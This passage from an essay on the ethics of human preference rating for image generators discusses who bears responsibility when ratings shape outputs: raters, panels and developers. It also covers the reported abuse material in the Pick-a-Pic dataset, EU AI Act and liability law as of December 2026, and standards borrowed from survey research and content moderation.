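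Under the authority account, raters have the power to decide. Their decision gives the developer a reason to follow it even if the developer thinks it is mistaken, much as a council's vote binds people who voted the other way. Coyne doesn't think a lone rater has this power. A group might acquire it if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions, which would make the group a kind of "mini-legislature".

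The table applies Coyne's recommendations to image tasks.

| Account | Example of an image task | Whom to choose | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Pick pictures in the developer's house style | People who judge as the developer does | Compare them with the developer's own | Majority vote is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | Find misspelt signs and extra fingers | Careful or expert observers | Measure agreement between raters | Majority vote is usually enough |
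| Evidence about preferences | Say whether a caricature is offensive | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Neither of the above, since people may really differ | Keep the share of votes on each side |
| Authority | Decide whether the generator may draw living politicians | A random or representative panel | Neither of the above | Whatever is fair, often majority rule |

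Under the extension account, the developer is entirely responsible. Coyne says the other two accounts spread responsibility to some degree, because they give the developer grounds not to interfere, but doesn't work out how much each party bears. For the tasks in the table, the division seems fairly clear. Someone who reports that a hand has five fingers is responsible for looking carefully and reporting honestly, and the developer is responsible for what it does with the report. A panel is responsible for its decision, and the developer for the question it asked and for agreeing to be bound by the decision.

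Coyne recommends separate rating exercises for separate qualities. On style, raters can act as an extension of the developer, since no fact settles the matter and companies have a legitimate interest in how their products look. On offensiveness, raters should provide evidence of a community's standards, and on political controversies they should have the authority to decide. Separate exercises cost more than a single one, and the developer must still decide how to weigh the results against each other. But when raters just pick the better picture, their choice combines all of these questions, and nobody can tell afterwards which one they were answering.

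### Responsibility laundering

The three accounts call for different recruitment and checks, so outsiders can compare what a developer says about its raters with how it treats them. Coyne warns about developers who present raters as independent witnesses or as representatives of the public, but still select, instruct and overrule them as if they were extensions of the developer. Some responsibility for harm then appears to pass to the raters, though the developer has kept most of it. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering", adapting a term from Rubel, Castro and Pham.

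HPD v3, the dataset used to train the reward model HPSv3, shows how this could happen with images. Ma and colleagues screened its annotators for agreement with professional artists and left out the pairs on which annotators disagreed most, both sensible ways to get consistent data. If a developer trained a generator using HPSv3 and answered complaints about its glossy pictures by saying that people like them, the developer would be making a claim about the public based on annotators screened for agreeing with artists. Laundering requires someone to use the raters as an excuse, so the words "human preference" in the dataset's name aren't laundering by themselves.

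Unclear instructions cause a different problem, which Coyne calls fragmentation. Some raters try to guess what the developer wants and others give their own opinion, so the dataset contains answers to different questions. The instructions for Microsoft's Copilot contractors could cause this. They set criteria for a good edit, which suits extension, but Cox reports that they also included the line "Your gut reaction as a human viewer matters", which suits collecting evidence about what people like. A contractor whose gut reaction to a sexualised edit is disgust can't tell whether that reaction should count.

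Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for a harm that nobody can fairly be held responsible for. Coyne treats the risk of such a gap as a reason to prefer extension, under which somebody always answers for the result. But extension also lets a few designers decide what everyone else sees, which Coyne says risks elitism and paternalism. Keeping somebody answerable and giving the public a say conflict less than they seem to. A developer could let a public panel decide what its generator may draw and still promise to compensate anyone the pictures harm, as a city pays for damage caused by a road that its voters approved.

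### When is a rater answerable?

Coyne's accounts tell us whose judgment a rating expresses, but not how much blame a particular rater deserves. The argument that raters usually deserve little has three premises:

1. A person is answerable for an outcome so far as they contributed to it, could have foreseen it and were free to act otherwise.
2. A typical rater contributes a tiny part of the training data, knows little about its use, and loses pay by refusing a task.
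3. The developer decides how to collect and use the ratings, can test the result, and can choose not to release it.

It follows that a typical rater is answerable for very little of what a generator does, and the developer for most of it. The first premise combines conditions that most philosophical accounts of responsibility include in some form. It refers to what a person could have foreseen, so people can't escape responsibility by deliberately staying ignorant. The second premise is the easiest to attack because it concerns only typical raters, and not all raters are typical.

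If a contractor clicks at random without really looking, the clicks shrink the gap between two pictures' scores without favouring either, so the contractor answers for poor work but hardly for bias. But hurried clicks may not be random. A quick glance might favour the prettier face, and the contractor would not easily notice that effect or foresee its consequences. The contractor's freedom also depends on the pace of work, and many data workers say they get too little time to answer accurately. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes auditing preference data for the influence of raters' own state. If such an audit found that exhausted people rate differently, much of the blame for their ratings would belong to whoever set the schedule.

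A harder case is that of a contractor who follows an instruction to pick the better of two sexualised edits of a stranger's photograph. The contractor can see what the pictures show, so ignorance is a weak excuse. But both edits already exist, and choosing one doesn't publish it. The harm, if any, comes later, when a developer uses the choice to make its editor better at such requests. The contractor was also asked only which edit was better, not whether the editor should make such pictures at all, so the developer can't treat the choice as permission.

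Following instructions is a weaker excuse when the harm is graver and clearer. If a picture appears to show the sexual abuse of a child, a rater who can report it should do so, whatever the criteria for a good edit. For more ambiguous pictures, a lot depends on what the rater would lose by refusing. Someone who could skip the task without losing anything has a weaker excuse than someone who needs the money for rent. The Copilot contractors who objected on the message board were doing part of what we could reasonably ask of them.

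A rater might deliberately push a personal view, for example by always choosing the White doctor so that the generator will draw more White doctors. This rater intends the outcome and acts freely, and is the most blameworthy of the four. But pushing a view isn't always wrong. A Pick-a-Pic user who chose watercolours every time followed the site's instructions. Always choosing the White doctor is different because the outcome wrongs other people.

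A rater with an agenda may also lie about individual pictures. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026) say that such misreporting isn't a major issue for today's AI platforms, but they expect it to matter more as AI systems make more consequential decisions. They look for "strategyproof" rules, under which nobody can gain by misreporting. One such rule settles each question by a separate vote and ignores how strongly people say they feel. Asking raters to choose between two pictures similarly prevents them from exaggerating, as they could on a 1-to-5 scale by giving a 1 to a picture that deserves a 3. But a reward model also uses those choices to score other pictures, so they aren't separate votes, and the researchers cite work showing that people can manipulate standard training on human feedback.

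The last case is a member of a representative panel. Suppose a developer picks 200 residents at random to vote on whether its generator may draw living politicians, tells them what their vote will change, and promises to follow the result. Each member has a real share in the decision, understands its effect and can vote either way. The members are therefore answerable for the decision in much the same way as councillors are, though those who voted against it are less so. Even a perfectly chosen panel can't consent on behalf of a woman whose photograph a user wants to sexualise. DIVE's raters were not such a panel, because they didn't mirror any population and no developer had promised to follow their judgments. If a developer can quietly ignore the votes it dislikes, the panel's members are only giving it advice and evidence.

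### One vote among 137,000

A rater might object that none of this matters, because the dataset for *ImageReward* contains about 137,000 comparisons and one more or less makes no difference. We can roughly calculate the difference it makes. Suppose that all 136,892 comparisons asked the same question, whether warm or plain light is better, and that 55 per cent of the votes went to warm light. Switching one vote from plain to warm widens the score gap by about:

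1 / (n p (1 − p)) = 1 / (136,892 × 0.55 × 0.45) ≈ 0.00003

Here n is the number of votes and p is the share for warm light. If the penalty strength β is 0.1, ideal training turns this into about three extra warm pictures in every 100,000. The effect would be too small to distinguish from random differences between training runs, and nobody could trace a picture to a vote. But a generator that made 100 million of these pictures would make about 3,000 more of them warm, which would be a lot for one click if the feature were harmful. Raters also seldom give just one rating, and the average Pick-a-Pic user made about 150.

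Another reply is that people can be responsible together for harm that none of them noticeably increases alone. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that slightly raises the electric current applied to a thousand victims. No single press makes any victim's pain noticeably worse, but together the presses cause agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

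If Parfit is right, having only one vote in 137,000 isn't a complete excuse. But his torturers know what they are doing together, while most raters work alone and learn little about the other raters or how developers will use their answers. His argument applies much more strongly to a group who agree on a message board to vote the same way. The developer combines ordinary raters' separate votes and decides what happens to all of them, so it can't excuse itself by saying that one vote makes little difference.

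### What developers answer for

If a small majority of raters prefer warm light, a generator's pictures may stay mixed or become nearly all warm, depending on how strongly the developer optimizes the model to match raters' preferences. The raters did the same thing in both cases. We can't neatly divide responsibility for the result between them and the developer, because strong optimization has no effect without some preference to amplify. But only the developer chose how strongly to optimize and could see the resulting pictures.

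Developers also decide who rates the pictures and what question the raters answer. The effects of screening raters, and of telling them to judge aesthetics or fidelity, suggest that either choice can change which picture wins even if no rater changes their mind. Developers therefore can't treat the raters' verdict as something they only discovered, because their own choices helped produce it.

Pooling the votes is another decision, though it can look like simple arithmetic. Wojtowicz and colleagues argue that standard training on human feedback largely sidesteps the question of how to reconcile people who disagree. Their method makes the consequences for each person explicit. For a choice between two options, it calculates a person's gain compared with tossing a coin:

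gain = (person's score for A − person's score for B) × (probability of A − ½)

In the earlier example of two pictures of a secretary, four-fifths of raters gave picture A a lead of 0.62 points, and the rest gave picture B a lead of 1.39. The trained generator produced A 92 per cent of the time. Someone in the majority gains 0.62 × 0.42, or about 0.26, while someone in the minority loses 1.39 × 0.42, or about 0.58. The average gain is about 0.09, so a developer who looks only at the average will see an improvement.

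Once the developer has both figures, it can limit how much any group may lose. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to find the model that does the most good overall within such limits, and they illustrate the results with people's preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot replies and trolley problems. The method has two weaknesses for images. It measures how much people care about a picture by how consistently they choose it, though the two can differ. It also adds up gains and losses over all the choices a model makes, so landscapes that a group likes could in principle make up for demeaning portraits.

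Testing matters because it determines what a developer could have foreseen. A company can generate a few thousand pictures of doctors before and after training on raters' judgments and compare who appears in them. If this test would have revealed a skew, the company can't plead ignorance just because it didn't run it. If the company finds a skew and releases the generator anyway, it does so knowingly.

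"The developer" is often several organisations. One group collects the votes, another trains a reward model on them, and a third uses the reward model on its own generator years later. The third group can't question the original voters, but it can still test the reward model's scores and its own generator's pictures. Responsibility can also shift down within one organisation. *Locating Risk*, a 2025 study of people who design rating tasks involving harmful content, found that protection for crowdworkers depended on the designers' personal beliefs and a "hodgepodge" of platform safeguards and company guidelines. The study concludes that this shifts responsibility onto individual designers, who may have little control over budgets or deadlines.

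### Abuse material in Pick-a-Pic

The clearest failure of care for rating data came to light in 2024, when Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues examined the Pick-a-Pic dataset in *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* They used Concept2Concept, a tool they had built to show which things tend to appear together in generated images. They drew ten random samples of 1,000 rows from the training data and kept the image the user preferred in each row, or a random one if the user declared a tie. A detection model then listed what each image contained.

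The researchers found child sexual abuse material, pornography, and sexualised images of women and girls. Users had chosen most of these images, so training on them would reward a generator for making similar ones. Kirstain and colleagues had filtered the dataset with a list of forbidden words, but the filter failed because the words in a prompt don't always reveal what is in the picture. The prompt "Japanese redhead woman", for instance, had produced an image of a naked person.

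Users, image generators and the dataset's creators all contributed to the sexual images in the dataset. Some users chose these images, although choosing between two bad pictures isn't necessarily an endorsement. In the published examples, the generators produced sexual content that the prompts hadn't explicitly requested. But the users were anonymous visitors to a website, and only the dataset's creators could check all the images before releasing them. Anyone who runs a public website where strangers can type any prompt should expect some sexual images, whereas a subtle preference for attractive faces is harder to foresee. The obvious precaution would have been to check the pictures as well as the words.

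When Abdel Magid and colleagues reported the flagged rows, the dataset's creators promptly took it offline. That was the right response, but it couldn't recall copies that other people had downloaded or undo what PickScore had already learned. In Abdel Magid and colleagues' 2026 tests, PickScore sexualised pictures of women more than any other scorer. Nobody has shown that the flagged images caused this. Still, organisations that use PickScore have had public warning about its training data since 2024, which makes it harder for them to say they couldn't have known.

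### The law in December 2026

European Union law places nearly all its duties on companies. The European Commission and national authorities began enforcing the EU's AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Article 53 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can include large image generators, to document how they trained the model and where the data came from, and to publish a summary of the training content. Providers must give the detailed documentation to regulators on request, but not to the public, and providers of most open-source models don't have to prepare it.

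Article 10 is more relevant to raters' work because it lists annotation and labelling among the steps that providers must manage properly. It also requires providers to examine their data for bias. However, it covers only high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, and an ordinary image generator usually isn't one. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* reports that a 2026 revision, the Digital Omnibus, delayed some of the Act's requirements and widened its bans.

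One of those bans took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), prohibits marketing or using AI systems that make realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. It also covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

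A developer can't escape this ban by showing that raters preferred the sexualised edit, because only the consent of the person pictured counts. But the ban covers less than many people would consider harmful. One of the requests the Copilot contractors reported, to shorten a woman's skirt, probably falls outside it unless the result shows intimate parts. The ban also doesn't seem aimed at raters, since someone who compares two finished edits neither sells the system nor makes the picture.

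The new Product Liability Directive, which deals with compensation, treats software as a product, so it can cover image generators. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and that it makes a company selling an AI agent under its own brand liable for harm to people, even without fault, but not for lost money. An injured person still has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage.

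Medically recognised psychological harm counts as damage under the directive, but discrimination and breaches of privacy don't trigger liability by themselves. Someone who became ill after an image-editing tool sexualised their photograph might therefore have a claim, if they could prove the tool was defective. A Black doctor could not claim merely because a generator draws only White doctors. Discrimination laws might help, but they weren't written with image generators' defaults in mind.

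The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps this left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies that contribute to an AI system. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still divided in October over whether to bring liability rules back.

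Employers' liability varies by country, but in general an employer must pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, and not for those of independent contractors. Many image raters are contractors hired through another company, so a victim might struggle to hold the developer liable for a rater's conduct. An EU directive on platform work, which member states must implement by 2 December 2026, presumes that people are employees when a platform directs and controls them, and this could make some raters' employers liable for their conduct. A victim will usually do better to sue the developer for its own decisions.

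None of these laws contains a rule about the people who rate pictures for an ordinary image generator. They don't specifically require a developer to recruit raters fairly, word the question neutrally or preserve disagreement among raters. They also don't establish whether a rater shares liability for a model's output, or give raters a specific right to refuse a disturbing comparison. General employment, data protection and criminal laws still apply, but a court would have to adapt them to this work.

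### Rating as survey research and content moderation

In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue instead that training on human feedback is best understood as a mix of survey research and content moderation, which already have professional standards. This training collects, filters and combines people's judgments, as a survey does, and the result determines what a model may produce, which resembles moderation. Their evidence is a critical reading of OpenAI's published reports and product documents since 2017, so it concerns language models, but image raters do both kinds of work too.

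The comparison with pollsters and moderators suggests that the organisation carries most of the responsibility, which agrees with the argument about typical raters. Respondents owe the pollster honest answers, but nobody blames them when a loaded question or a poor sample makes a poll misleading, because the pollster owes everyone else a sound method. A company is likewise responsible for the rules its moderators apply, though the moderators may answer for careless decisions.

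D'Alonzo and colleagues find that current practice falls short of survey standards. One standard is construct validity, which means that a question measures what researchers say it measures. For example, a click on the picture someone prefers isn't a valid measure of fidelity. Another is defining the population, which would require a developer to say, before recruiting anyone, whose preferences its generator is supposed to reflect. Survey researchers would also publish the exact wording of their questions, describe who took part and test whether people give the same answer twice.

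Developers could borrow from content moderation by publishing their rules, giving reasons for decisions and offering a way to appeal. EU law already requires online platforms to give users reasons for removing their posts. But if training on ratings has taught an image generator to produce a cheerful face when a user asks for a grieving one, the user isn't told and has nowhere to complain. D'Alonzo and colleagues argue that the normative constraints in language models are so deeply embedded that outsiders struggle to examine them. They conclude that developers don't currently disclose enough for anyone to judge whether a model reflects a range of views.

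These standards would cost money. Publishing detailed moderation rules can help people evade them, and publishing information about a small group of raters may expose individuals. Even a perfect survey of what people think wouldn't settle whether the majority's taste should decide what everyone gets, which is the question Coyne tries to answer with the authority account.

The comparison also contains a conflict, because survey respondents are supposed to say what they really think, while moderators are supposed to apply the same rules whatever they think. In Coyne's terms, this combines evidence with extension, which Coyne considers usually inconsistent. A developer could avoid the conflict by asking raters separately which picture they like and whether it breaks a written rule. The Copilot contractors could then have chosen the better-made edit and also recorded that nobody should have made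 it.
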